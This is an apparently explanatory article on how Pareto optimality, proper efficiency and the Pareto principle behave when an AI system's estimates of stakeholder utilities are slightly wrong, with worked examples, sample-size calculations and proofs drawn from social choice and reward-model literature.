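# Which fairness and efficiency criteria survive noisy estimates of stakeholder preferences

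## What it means for a criterion to survive estimation error

Social choice theory studies how to combine the preferences of several people into one decision. Economists and philosophers in the field have proposed many criteria that a good collective decision should meet. Some concern efficiency, meaning that the decision shouldn't pass up a chance to benefit someone without harming anyone else. Others concern fairness, for instance that the decision should give priority to whoever ends up worst off. Most of these criteria are stated for a decision-maker who knows what each person wants. An AI system that acts for many people has only estimates of what they want, and these are always a little wrong.

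Some criteria tolerate estimation error well. If the estimates are off by a hundredth, the decision misses the criterion by about a hundredth. For others, any error, however small, can lead to a decision that misses by a wide margin.

### From true utilities to a chosen option

Each stakeholder i (a person or group that the decision affects) has a true utility u_i(x) for each option x, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good x is for i. The system has only an estimate of each utility. The estimation error, η, is the largest gap between a true utility and its estimate across all stakeholders and options. An aggregation rule takes the estimates and returns one option. How good that option is for the stakeholders depends on their true utilities, so a criterion is of value to them only if it holds at those utilities.

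Take two groups, three options and η = 0.01:

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Group 1 is indifferent between A and B, and group 2 strongly prefers B, so there is no case for choosing A. But suppose the estimate for A is (0.51, 0.10), while the estimates for B and C are exact. Now A looks like the best option for group 1, and B seems to leave that group worse off than A would.

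In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) elicited preferences about how donor hearts are allocated in the US and trained a policy on them. They asked 26 people to compare hypothetical results of the transplant system, described by six measures such as life years gained per donor and survival on the waiting list. They modelled each person's utility as a weighted sum of the six measures. Their algorithm needed only about 40 comparisons per person to reach its target error of 0.05, because it had just six weights to estimate and chose each question based on earlier answers. Its guarantee also assumes answers without noise. The researchers then averaged the weights across people and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility. In simulation, the policy achieved 95%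 of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for current US policy.

That 95% does not measure estimation error, because Zilberstein and colleagues scored the policy with the elicited utility function. Any error in the weights therefore carries over to the score. They checked the estimates separately, using ten further comparisons per person. The learned utilities matched 75.8% of those answers exactly and 91.2% within a tolerance of 0.1.

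### Where the estimates come from

The simplest source is ratings. Members of a group score each option from 0 to 1, and the group's utility for the option is the mean score. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, then links the amount of data to η. For n independent scores between 0 and 1,

P(|sample mean − true mean| ≥ η) ≤ 2·exp(−2nη²).

With two groups and three options, the example above has six means. The chance that at least one of them is off by η or more is at most the sum of the six separate chances (the union bound), or 12·exp(−2nη²). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln(240)/(2η²). For η = 0.01, that is about 27,400 ratings for each mean. If every respondent rates all three options, about 27,400 respondents from each group are enough.

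Halving η takes four times the data. An η of 0.05 needs only about 1,100 ratings per mean, compared with 27,400 at η = 0.01. Adding options raises the requirement much more slowly, and even six million means at η = 0.01 would need only about 96,500 ratings each. Hoeffding's inequality also allows for the widest possible spread of scores. If their standard deviation were 0.2, a normal approximation would reduce the 27,400 to roughly 2,800. These sample sizes don't guarantee the stated precision if the respondents are not a random sample of their group.

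For language models, preference estimates usually come from comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations, ratings and critiques as other kinds of feedback, but in the standard method an annotator sees two responses and picks the better one. Developers then use these choices to fit a reward model, a scoring function that predicts how desirable an output is.

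The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that a person picks x over y with probability

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

When two options have equal utility, people pick each half the time, and when the gap is several units, they almost always pick the one with higher utility. The estimate is the set of utilities that makes the observed choices most probable. If group 2's utilities in the example are on this scale, its members pick B over A 69% of the time and C over B 52.5% of the time.

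Adding a constant to all of a group's utilities changes none of these probabilities, so the model recovers only differences between utilities. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) point this out in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* and fix the level by convention, requiring the utilities to sum to zero. This is harmless for Pareto criteria, which only compare a group's utility for one option with the same group's utility for another. But a rule based on the lowest utility across groups needs levels that mean the same thing in each group, and comparisons don't supply them.

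If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the remaining error is sampling error, which shrinks with more data. Han and colleagues bound the largest error in any utility difference, which is between one and two times η under their convention. They show that it goes to zero as the numbers of options and comparisons grow, provided every pair has a large enough chance of being compared. The pattern of comparisons also matters. If only a thin chain of other comparisons links two options, the estimate of their utility difference stays imprecise. *Islands of Stability* (2026), a paper on learning stable matchings, starts from the same two inequalities as the ratings calculation and applies them to the number of comparisons each object wins.

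The error caused by a wrong model is different because more data doesn't remove it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when no Bradley-Terry model fits the data, training converges to the closest one. In their simulations, as the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 when the data followed the model. It fell only from 0.102 to 0.066 when the data broke the model's assumptions.

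The closest model can even rank the options in the wrong order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers evaluators who notice some differences between options more easily than others. Suppose X is truly best, Y second and Z worst. Evaluators pick X over Y 52.5% of the time, X over Z also 52.5% (the gap is large but hard to notice), and Y over Z 62%. The majority picks the better option in every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks Y first, with scores of about 0.33 for Y, 0.27 for X and zero for Z. The model gives each option a single score, and Y's larger margin over Z raises its score above X's. Collecting more votes from these evaluators would not correct the order.

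Xing shows that if attention is equally weak everywhere, the estimated utilities keep their order and shrink by a common factor. But if one group answers with half the attention of another, its estimated utilities would be half as large, and a plain average would give its preferences half the weight.

Xing found some evidence of misfit in 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between the answers of two language models. No single score per model can reproduce about 4.2% of the pattern in the votes (measured in squared log-odds), whereas sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing grants that pooling many prompts and voters could cause it even if every voter paid attention. Pooling people who disagree also creates a separate problem, because the fitted score then behaves like a voting rule.

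There may also be no fixed true utility to estimate. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people the same choices between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants departed from their own usual answer roughly 10–18% of the time. Repeated questions will average out this variation if it is noise, but if the preferences themselves change, an η of 0.01 may be more precise than the preferences it is supposed to measure.

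A theorem that assumes the estimates are within η of the true values covers both sampling error and model error, but there is a method for making η small only when the error comes from sampling.

### Pareto optimality and the Pareto principle

An option is strongly Pareto optimal if no other option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. It is weakly Pareto optimal if no other option is better for everyone. Strong optimality implies weak optimality. In the example, B and C are strongly optimal. A is only weakly optimal, because switching to B would make group 2 better off and leave group 1 equally well off. With the estimate (0.51, 0.10), A looks strongly optimal too, because every alternative now seems worse for group 1.

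The labels "weak" and "strong" are easy to mix up because some papers also apply them to improvements, where the labels are reversed. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (Boehmer and Dierking, 2026) defines a strong Pareto improvement as a switch that makes every voter strictly better off, and a weak Pareto improvement as one that makes at least one voter better off and none worse off. An option with no strong improvement is weakly optimal, and an option with no weak improvement is strongly optimal. The switch from A to B is a weak improvement, so A is not strongly optimal.

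Both definitions have approximate versions with a tolerance ε, which is how far a criterion may fall short before it counts as failed. An option is approximately Pareto optimal in the weak form if no other option raises every person's utility by more than ε. It is approximately Pareto optimal in the strong form if no other option raises one person's utility by more than ε while lowering nobody's. Setting ε = 0 gives the exact definitions. The value of ε is a decision about how much failure to accept, whereas η describes how good the estimates are.

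A tolerance ε can also be so large that it makes a criterion trivial. Nascimento (2025) points out in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that every social ranking passes once ε is as large as the whole range of the social utility function. Likewise, on a scale from 0 to 1, every option is approximately optimal at ε = 1.

The Pareto principle is a condition on a social ranking, which orders all the options from best to worst for the group, whereas Pareto optimality is a property of a single option. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, defines a weak and a strong version of the principle. The weak version requires the ranking to put x above y if everyone is better off with x than with y. The strong version requires x to rank at least as high as y if nobody is worse off with x, and higher if somebody is also better off.

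If a ranking obeys the strong principle, its top option is strongly optimal, since any option that was better for someone and worse for no one would have to rank higher. The converse does not hold, because a rule could pick B by drawing lots, without ranking the options, and B would still be strongly optimal. The principle is also more demanding because it applies to every pair of options, including pairs that no sensible rule would choose from.

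### Three tests

"This criterion survives estimation error" can mean several different things, and a rule may pass one test while failing another.

1. *Persistence.* If an option meets the criterion on the estimates, does it meet the criterion in truth, within some tolerance ε? The useful answers give an ε that shrinks to zero along with η, such as ε = 2η.
2. *Continuity.* If the estimates change a little, do the true utilities of the chosen option change only a little?
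3. *Regret.* How much true welfare does the group lose because the rule optimises the estimates instead of the true utilities?

Strong Pareto optimality fails the persistence test in the running example. A is strongly Pareto optimal on the estimates but not in truth, and it satisfies the approximate version only at a tolerance of 0.80 or more. A lemma from Pukdee and colleagues shows that an estimated difference has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true difference. Group 2's gap of 0.80 between A and B therefore keeps its sign at η = 0.01, but Group 1's gap is zero, so no error is small enough to meet the lemma's condition. Better data wouldn't help, because an estimate of 0.501 for A would make A appear strongly Pareto optimal just as 0.51 does.

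Some forms of continuity are stronger than others. A rule is Lipschitz continuous if the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Hölder continuity is weaker, requiring only that the output change by at most a fixed multiple of the input change raised to some power no greater than 1. With a power of one half and a multiple of 1, an error of 0.01 can change the output by 0.1. The output still converges as the data improves, but much more slowly. Continuity alone isn't worth much, because a rule that always returns A always produces the same utilities and is therefore continuous, even though it ignores everyone's preferences.

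A rule can have low regret without being continuous, even with only two options. Suppose the options are D = (0.90, 0.12) and E = (0.10, 0.90), and the rule picks the one with the higher average utility. The true averages are 0.51 for D and 0.50 for E, so the rule should pick D. If every estimate is 0.01 too low for D and 0.01 too high for E, the estimated averages become 0.50 and 0.51, and the rule picks E.

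The average falls by 0.01. Under this rule it could never fall by more than 2η = 0.02, because each option's estimated average is off by at most η. Regret is therefore small for someone who cares only about the average, but errors of a hundredth cause group 1 to drop from 0.90 to 0.10 and group 2 to rise from 0.12 to 0.90.

Picking options at random, with better odds for better scores, makes the jump less abrupt. Language model training does something like this. In the standard objective that Halpern and colleagues describe, the ideal trained model gives each response its original probability times exp(β·score), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where β sets how strongly training pushes towards high scores. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and differ in score by 0.02. At β = 1 the odds between them are 1.02 to 1, so an error that reverses the gap barely matters.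 At β = 100 the odds are 7.4 to 1, and the same error reverses them. But with a low β, the model often gives the worse response even when the estimates are right.

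## Strong and weak Pareto optimality when utilities are slightly wrong

On a finite menu, small errors in utilities don't change which options are strongly or weakly Pareto optimal, as long as nobody is close to indifferent between two options. The running example, where A is worth (0.50, 0.10), B (0.50, 0.90) and C (0.20, 1.00), does not meet this condition because group 1 is exactly indifferent between A and B.

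### Gaps and ties

Each estimated utility is off by at most η, so the estimated difference between two utilities is off by at most 2η. If each person's utilities for any two options differ by more than 2η, all the estimated differences have the right sign, and everyone's estimated ranking of the options is their true ranking. Pareto optimality, strong or weak, depends only on those rankings, so the estimated utilities give the same set of optimal options as the true ones. The strong and weak forms coincide when there are no ties, because a switch that hurts nobody must benefit everybody.

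If B were worth 0.52 to group 1, the smallest gap in the example would be 0.02, and the estimates would give the right answer for any η below 0.01. A developer who sees only the estimates can run a similar check, because an estimated gap of more than 2η always has the right sign.

Most options don't need large gaps everywhere to keep looking strongly optimal. B is strongly optimal because every switch away from it hurts someone. Moving to C lowers group 1's utility by 0.30, and moving to A lowers group 2's by 0.80. B therefore keeps looking strongly optimal for any η below 0.15. For C the limit is 0.05, since moving to B lowers group 2's utility by only 0.10. Search algorithms use margins of this kind. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026), which looks for language model prompts that do well on several objectives, computes a "Pareto gap" for each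 prompt. The gap measures how hard it is to tell whether the prompt is Pareto optimal, and the algorithm uses it to decide which prompts to stop testing.

A has no margin, so an error of 0.01 could make it look strongly optimal even though it leaves group 2 worse off by 0.80 with no gain to group 1. Exact ties arise easily, because if two options differ only in how they treat one group, everyone else may well be indifferent between them.

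### Weak optimality holds within 2η

Suppose x is weakly Pareto optimal on the estimates, and write û_i for the estimate of u_i. Take any other option y. Since y doesn't look better for everyone, there is at least one person i with û_i(y) ≤ û_i(x). For that person,

u_i(y) ≤ û_i(y) + η ≤ û_i(x) + η ≤ u_i(x) + 2η.

So y raises i's true utility by at most 2η, and no option can raise everyone's by more than that. This makes x approximately Pareto optimal in the weak form, with ε = 2η. The argument works for infinite menus and any number of people.

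Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, prove a version for models trained on several objectives, such as accuracy and fairness. They give each objective its own error bound, so the tolerance is tighter for objectives that can be measured well from the data. A lemma in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model* (2025) applies the same idea to an option's shortfall, which is the largest gain that switching to another option could give everyone at once. The estimated shortfall differs from the true one by at most the largest error in any estimated difference between two options, which here is at most 2η.

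The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose X is worth 0.50 to everyone, Y is worth 0.519 to everyone, and η = 0.01. If the estimates are 0.51 for X and 0.509 for Y, X looks optimal even though everyone would gain 0.019 by switching to Y. More data won't always help. *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022) considers data with a bias of up to D that sampling cannot remove. In some cases, an option that is almost 2D worse than another on every objective then cannot be distinguished from a Pareto optimal one.

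The example with X and Y also shows that *exact* weak optimality can fail at any fixed η. Near-ties produce more troubling cases. Suppose A is truly worth 0.495 to group 1, so that B is better for both groups, but the estimate is 0.505. A then looks strongly optimal when it is not even weakly optimal. The 2η guarantee still holds, because group 1 would gain only 0.005 from a move to B. But group 2 would gain 0.80, which the weak form ignores because it counts only gains that everyone shares.

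Weak optimality is robust partly because it is easy to satisfy. If one person in a group of 100 is indifferent between two options, neither option can rule out the other, however strongly the other 99 prefer one of them. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, also describe weak optimality as normatively less satisfactory than strong optimality.

Strong optimality has no bound that shrinks with η. Let X give two people utilities of (0.5, 0) and Y give them (0.5, 1). Suppose Y is estimated correctly but X is estimated at (0.5 + η, 0). X then looks strongly optimal for every η above zero, yet switching to Y would raise person 2 from the bottom of the scale to the top without making person 1 worse off. Only the trivial tolerance of ε = 1 covers every such case. An option that looks strongly optimal therefore has only the 2η guarantee for weak optimality, which applies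 because any option that is strongly optimal on the estimates is also weakly optimal on them.

Errors do much less harm by excluding good options than by admitting bad ones. If an option x on a finite menu doesn't look strongly optimal, some other option y does, and y looks at least as good as x for everyone. In truth, then, y leaves nobody more than 2η worse off than x. The list of options that look strongly optimal therefore contains a close substitute for every option it leaves out. Súkeník and Lampert call it surprising that the optima on the training data come close to every true optimum, while some of them may be far from any true optimum. In the running example, a committee that received the full list would find B and C on it, but also A, with no sign that anything was wrong.

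### What happens as the estimates improve

If the same option keeps looking weakly optimal as η shrinks to zero, its tolerance of 2η also shrinks to zero, so in the limit the option is weakly optimal without any tolerance. On a finite menu, an option that isn't weakly optimal has a positive shortfall, and it stops looking weakly optimal once 2η falls below that shortfall. The version of A worth 0.495 to group 1 has a shortfall of 0.005, so it stops looking weakly optimal once η falls below 0.0025.

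Strong optimality offers no such point, since any error in A's favour, however small, keeps A looking strongly optimal.

With infinitely many options, the system may choose a slightly different option each time the estimates improve, so the behaviour of the whole optimal set matters. Tanino (1986), in *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis in Convex Vector Optimization*, treats the set of strongly optimal utility combinations as the output of a function. The input is a parameter that describes the problem, and here that parameter would be the estimates. He asks whether this function has two properties:

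- It is *upper semicontinuous* if limits stay in the set. Suppose the parameter converges to its true value, and a sequence of points, each strongly optimal for the parameter at that stage, converges as well. Then the limit must be strongly optimal at the true value.
- It is *lower semicontinuous* if every strongly optimal point at the true value is the limit of points that were strongly optimal along the way.

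Upper semicontinuity rules out impostors like A, and lower semicontinuity means that no true optimum goes missing.

Tanino's first theorem gives upper semicontinuity for convex problems under three conditions. The problem must still have feasible options after any small change in the parameter, the limit of reachable utility combinations must be reachable, and the strongly and weakly optimal points must be the same at the true parameter. If a sequence of optimal points had a limit that was not weakly optimal as the parameter approached its true value, some reachable point would be strictly better for everyone than that limit. Points close to this better point would be reachable just before the limit and would beat the points in the sequence, which is impossible because those points are optimal. So the limit is weakly optimal, and the third condition makes it strongly optimal.

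The second theorem gives lower semicontinuity without requiring the strong and weak sets to coincide. It requires feasibility after small changes, as before, and a closedness condition that holds both at and near the true parameter.

Tanino's convexity assumption is demanding because it applies to the options and the parameter jointly, and there is no reason to expect estimation errors to fit that pattern. But he also lists versions without it. Upper semicontinuity holds if the reachable set varies continuously and the strong and weak sets coincide. Lower semicontinuity holds if the reachable sets vary continuously and stay bounded, and every reachable point has a strongly optimal point at least as good for everyone. A finite menu with utilities between 0 and 1, or the set of all lotteries over such a menu, meets all of these conditions, except that the strong and weak sets may differ.

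That last condition fails in the running example because A is weakly but not strongly optimal. It still fails if lotteries are allowed, because group 1 is indifferent between A, B and every lottery between them, so even the smallest error in A's favour makes A look like the group's single best choice. Some of the convex sets that bargaining theorists study do satisfy the condition.

### A limit that fails with exact utilities

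With three people, strong optimality can disappear in the limit even if the utilities are exact. Che and colleagues show this with a convex set adapted from a 1953 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell. One family of options traces an arc of a circle, giving the three people utilities (sin θ, cos θ, 0) for θ from 0 up to some angle below 90 degrees. Another option, V, gives them (0, 1, 1), and lotteries over all of these options are also available.

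Every option on the arc with θ above zero is strongly optimal. If we weight the three utilities by sin θ, cos θ and (1 − cos θ)/2, the option at angle θ scores sin²θ + cos²θ = 1. Every other point on the arc scores less, and so does V, which scores (1 + cos θ)/2. Because all three weights are positive, any option that was at least as good for everyone and better for someone would score more than 1, and no option does.

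As θ shrinks to zero, the strongly optimal options approach K = (0, 1, 0). K itself is not strongly optimal, because V is just as good for persons 1 and 2 and gives person 3 a utility of 1 instead of 0, a difference equal to the whole utility scale.

The options just before the limit are hardly more attractive. At θ = 0.01 radians, the utilities are about (0.01, 0.99995, 0). Switching to V would raise person 3 from 0 to 1 and leave person 2 very slightly better off. The option is strongly optimal only because person 1 would lose 0.01.

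With two people and a fixed convex set, strongly optimal points can't converge to a point that is only weakly optimal. Suppose the limit gives person 1 the highest utility available, and some option v gives person 1 the same and person 2 more. The earlier points are strongly optimal, so v can't dominate them, and they must give person 2 at least as much as v does. But then they couldn't have converged to the limit. Che and colleagues prove this for points that maximise positively weighted sums. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Adversarial Online Learning* (2016) gives a general proof that the strongly optimal points of such a set are closed, meaning that they contain all their limits, and uses a similar cone to show that this can fail in three dimensions. The result is of limited use for noisy preferences because it requires a fixed set of reachable utilities, and the set changes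 with the estimates. That is why A can look strongly optimal even with only two groups.

### Positive weights

A system can avoid options like A by maximising a weighted sum in which everybody counts. Let the weights w_i be positive and sum to 1, and let x maximise the weighted sum of the *estimates*. For any other option y, the weighted sum of errors is at most η for each option, so

Σ w_i u_i(y) ≤ Σ w_i û_i(y) + η ≤ Σ w_i û_i(x) + η ≤ Σ w_i u_i(x) + 2η.

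The regret, measured by this weighted sum, is at most 2η. Suppose that switching from x to y would make nobody worse off. Then every term w_i·(u_i(y) − u_i(x)) is nonnegative and the terms sum to at most 2η, so each term is at most 2η. Person j can therefore gain at most 2η/w_j unless someone else loses, a bound that strong optimality lacked. If w_min is the smallest weight, x is approximately Pareto optimal in the strong form with ε = 2η/w_min.

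In the running example with equal weights, the estimated averages are 0.305 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.60 for C, so the system picks B. By the bound, neither group could gain more than 0.04 without the other losing. With A estimated at (0.51, 0.10), the system picks A only if group 2's weight is below about 0.012. If all four estimates for A and B were off by 0.01 in A's favour, it could pick A at any weight below 0.025. At 0.025 the bound for group 2 is 0.02/0.025 = 0.80, which is exactly what group 2 loses if the system picks A instead of B, so the bound can't be improved in general.

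The weights don't have to be fixed in advance. The proof uses only η, so the guarantee holds for all weights at once. Súkeník and Lampert emphasise this for a wider class of formulas, with the 2η multiplied by a constant for how sensitive the formula is to its inputs. A developer can try a thousand sets of weights on the same data without weakening the statistical guarantee. (That is unlike ordinary tuning on a validation set, where every extra attempt makes a lucky result more likely.)

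Zero weights cause trouble even when ties are broken sensibly. Che and colleagues prove that in a closed convex set, an option is strongly optimal exactly when it survives several rounds of weighted maximisation. Earlier rounds may give some people zero weight, but the last must give everyone a positive weight. With exact utilities, a first round that counts only group 1 leaves A and B tied, and a second round with equal weights picks B. With the estimate of 0.51, A wins the first round outright and B is eliminated before the second. A cautious system could keep every option within 2η of the top estimated score, which would keep B for the second round. The true winner of the first round is always kept under this rule, and the final choice's true first-round score is at most 4η below that winner's.

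Positive weights have two drawbacks. The first is that they can't select every strongly optimal option on a finite menu. Add a fourth option F worth (0.30, 0.94) to the example. F is strongly optimal because no other option is at least as good for both groups, but a lottery with a one-third chance of B and a two-thirds chance of C gives (0.30, 0.967) on average. *The comparative statics of dominance* (2025) states the general rule that an option maximises some sum with strictly positive weights exactly when no lottery over the menu is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. So no choice of positive weights selects F. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the groups would accept the lottery.

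The second problem is more serious because it grows with the number of stakeholders. With n people and equal weights, each weight is 1/n and the tolerance is 2nη. For 100 people and η = 0.01, the tolerance is 2, which guarantees nothing when utilities run from 0 to 1. Suppose 99 people are indifferent between two options and the last person gains 0.80 from the second. In the worst case, all the errors favour the first option, and an η just above 0.004 is enough to make it win. Reducing the tolerance to 0.10 for 100 groups would require an η of 0.0005. With three options, by the Hoeffding calculation for ratings, that takes almost 19 million ratings for each mean.

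Those figures assume the errors are all in the same direction. Independent errors would mostly cancel in the average, so the tolerance would grow roughly with the square root of n instead of n. But a shared bias, such as a wrong model of how people choose, wouldn't cancel.

### Proper efficiency and lopsided trades

On the estimates, A is strongly optimal only because moving to B appears to lower group 1's utility by 0.01, even though it appears to raise group 2's by 0.80, which is 80 times as much. In *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, Geoffrion (1967) proposed a stricter criterion that excludes options for which the ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit. An option is *properly efficient* if it is strongly optimal and there is a single number M such that whenever a switch benefits one person, somebody else loses at least 1/M times as much.

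Some strongly optimal options fail this test. Suppose two people can have any pair of utilities (sin θ, cos θ). The option at θ = 0 gives (0, 1). Moving a small angle θ along the arc raises person 1's utility by about θ and lowers person 2's by only about θ²/2. The ratio of gain to loss is about 2/θ, which exceeds any M once θ is small enough. Geoffrion objects to such points because almost anyone who still wanted more for person 1 would accept the trade.

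He proved that every option that maximises a weighted sum of utilities with positive weights is properly efficient. M can be the number of people times the largest ratio between two weights. If the menu is convex and the utilities are concave, every properly efficient option maximises some sum of this kind.

On a finite menu, every strongly optimal option is properly efficient for some M, because there are only finitely many ratios. What matters under estimation error is how large M is. Suppose x is properly efficient on the estimates with ratio M, and a switch to y would in truth give person i a gain of g and hurt nobody. The estimated gain is at least g − 2η. Any loss that appears on the estimates is at most 2η, since there is no true loss. Proper efficiency then requires g − 2η ≤ M·2η, so

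g ≤ 2η(1 + M).

If the estimates show no gain for i, g is at most 2η, which also satisfies the bound. An option with a moderate M on the estimates is therefore approximately Pareto optimal in the strong sense, whatever rule selected it.

A developer can apply this test without knowing the true utilities or choosing any weights. With A estimated at (0.51, 0.10) and η = 0.01, the largest ratio for B is 1/3 (from the move to C), so nobody could gain more than about 0.027 from leaving B unless someone lost. For C, the ratio is 3 and the bound is 0.08. For A, the ratio is 80 and the bound is 1.62, which is too large to be useful, and this is the correct result for A.

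The ratio also explains the failure in the three-person example. Every option on the arc with θ above zero is properly efficient, but switching to V gains person 3 1 unit of utility and loses person 1 only sin θ. The ratio of gain to loss is about 100 at θ = 0.01 and grows without limit as θ approaches zero and the options approach K. The weights that select options near K also give person 3 very little weight. When the other two weights are sin θ and cos θ, person 3's weight can be at most 1 − cos θ, which is about 0.00005 at θ = 0.01.

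A lower bound on the weights prevents this. Suppose that at each stage the system maximises a weighted sum of the estimates with every weight at least 0.1, and that its choices converge as η goes to zero. Some subsequence of the weights also converges, and its limits are still at least 0.1. The limit of the choices maximises the weighted sum of the true utilities with those limiting weights, so it is strongly optimal. In the three-person example, this bound rules out every option on the arc that gives person 1 less than about 0.53.

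The options that the floor excludes are all strongly optimal. Without a floor, positive weights can select points arbitrarily close to any strongly optimal point of a closed and bounded convex set. Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved this in 1953, and *The Structure of Admissible Points with Respect to Cone Dominance* (Bitran and Magnanti, 1977) extended it to more general ways of comparing options. But getting close to some of these points can require weights near zero, which weakens the guarantee of 2η/w_j. On the arc for two people, the point that gives person 1 only 0.01 needs a weight of about 0.01 on person 1. At η = 0.01, the bound on what person 1 could gain without making person 2 worse off would be about 2, so the estimates would have to be far more precise for the guarantee to be useful there.

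## The Pareto principle for social rankings and its approximate form

Reward models and systems that maximise a weighted sum rank all the options, not only the best one. The Pareto principle applies to the whole ranking. If the options include lotteries, then under standard assumptions only weighted sums of individual utilities obey the principle. A ranking that almost obeys it is also almost a weighted sum, so we can work out how much damage noisy estimates can do.

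### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the exact result in 1955. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a planner who ranks lotteries on behalf of a group. The planner and all the members of the group follow expected utility theory, so each of them values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Write S for the planner's utility. Harsanyi assumed *Pareto indifference*: if everyone in the group is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. It follows that there are weights a_i and a constant b with

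S(x) = Σ a_i u_i(x) + b.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with fifty-fifty gambles. Suppose outcomes with any pair of utilities are available, and set S(0, 0) = 0. One coin flip gives two groups utilities of (0.5, 0.9) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Another gives (0.5, 0) on heads and (0, 0.9) on tails. Both flips are worth 0.25 to group 1 and 0.45 to group 2, so the planner must be indifferent between them, which means S(0.5, 0.9) = S(0.5, 0) + S(0, 0.9).

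In the same way, (0.5, 0) is worth as much to each group as an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 0), so S(0.5, 0) is half of S(1, 0). Likewise, S(0, 0.9) is 0.9 times S(0, 1). The planner's utility is therefore a weighted sum, with weights S(1, 0) and S(0, 1). Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out, but later authors have given several correct ones.

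Pareto indifference does not guarantee that the weights are positive. A planner who wants group 1 to do as badly as possible also satisfies it, with a negative weight on group 1. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, work out which version of the principle gives which signs:

| If the planner's ranking satisfies | then the weights can be |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | any real numbers |
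| The semistrong principle: x ranks at least as high as y if nobody is worse off with x | nonnegative |
| The strong principle: in addition, x ranks higher if somebody is better off | strictly positive |

In the coin-flip argument, the semistrong principle makes S(1, 0) at least as high as S(0, 0), and the strong principle makes it higher.

The weak principle, which applies only when everyone is strictly better off, gives nonnegative weights that are not all zero if there is at least one pair of options that everyone ranks strictly the same way. De Meyer and Mongin show why this assumption is needed with an example of two people, one of whom is indifferent between all options. No change then makes everyone strictly better off, so the weak principle never applies, and the planner can exactly reverse the other person's ranking.

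None of these conditions determines how large the weights should be. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, give an example with two equally large populations choosing between options a and b, where b is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, 90% value a at 1 and 10% at −1. In the second, 30% value it at 1 and 70% at −1. The population averages add up to 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so an equally weighted sum favours a. If the second population's utilities were 3 and −3 instead, the total would be −0.4 and b would win, although every individual would still make the same choices. Both sums satisfy the strong principle, so the principle doesn't determine which one to use.

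### Small violations mean a nearby weighted sum

Nascimento relaxes the semistrong principle by a tolerance ε. Whenever nobody is worse off with x than with y, the planner's utility must satisfy

S(x) ≥ S(y) − ε.

The planner may now rank y above x by a margin of at most ε. Nascimento proves that S satisfies this condition if and only if there are nonnegative weights a_i and a constant b such that S(x) differs from Σ a_i u_i(x) + b by at most ε/2 for every lottery x.

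One direction is easy to prove. If nobody is worse off with x than with y, the weighted sum ranks x at least as high as y. S differs from the sum by at most ε/2 at x and at y, so S(y) can't exceed S(x) by more than ε. The converse is less obvious because a single set of weights has to fit every pair of options, even though the planner might violate unanimity in different ways for different pairs.

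For lotteries over a finite menu, there is an exact formula. Let w range over all weighted sums with nonnegative weights, plus a constant. Then

min_w max_x |S(x) − w(x)| = ½ · max { S(y) − S(x) : u_i(x) ≥ u_i(y) for all i }.

The left side is the distance from S to the nearest weighted sum, and the right side is half the planner's worst violation of the semistrong principle.

Suppose a planner faces the menu A = (0.50, 0.10), B = (0.50, 0.90), C = (0.20, 1.00) and F = (0.30, 0.94), where each pair lists the utilities of groups 1 and 2. The planner scores each option by the utility of its worse-off group, which gives 0.10, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, and values lotteries at their average score. A lottery with a 1/30 chance of A, a 3/10 chance of B and a 2/3 chance of C is worth 0.30 to group 1 and 0.94 to group 2, the same as F. But the planner values the lottery at about 0.287 and F at 0.30. This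 difference of 0.0133 is the largest violation of the Pareto principle on this menu, so by the formula the nearest weighted sum, with weights of 7/6 for group 1 and 1/2 for group 2, is always within 0.0067 of the planner's utility.

### The minimax proof

Nascimento proves the formula by studying a game between two players. One picks a pair of lotteries x and y, and the other picks nonnegative weights. The first player wants to make the following number large, and the second wants to make it small:

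G = S(y) − S(x) + Σ a_i (u_i(x) − u_i(y)).

If the second player chooses the weights first, the first player then picks the pair with the largest G. This G is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the residual S − Σ a_i u_i. If the difference is ε, subtracting their midpoint leaves a residual between −ε/2 and ε/2, which is why the factor of one half appears.

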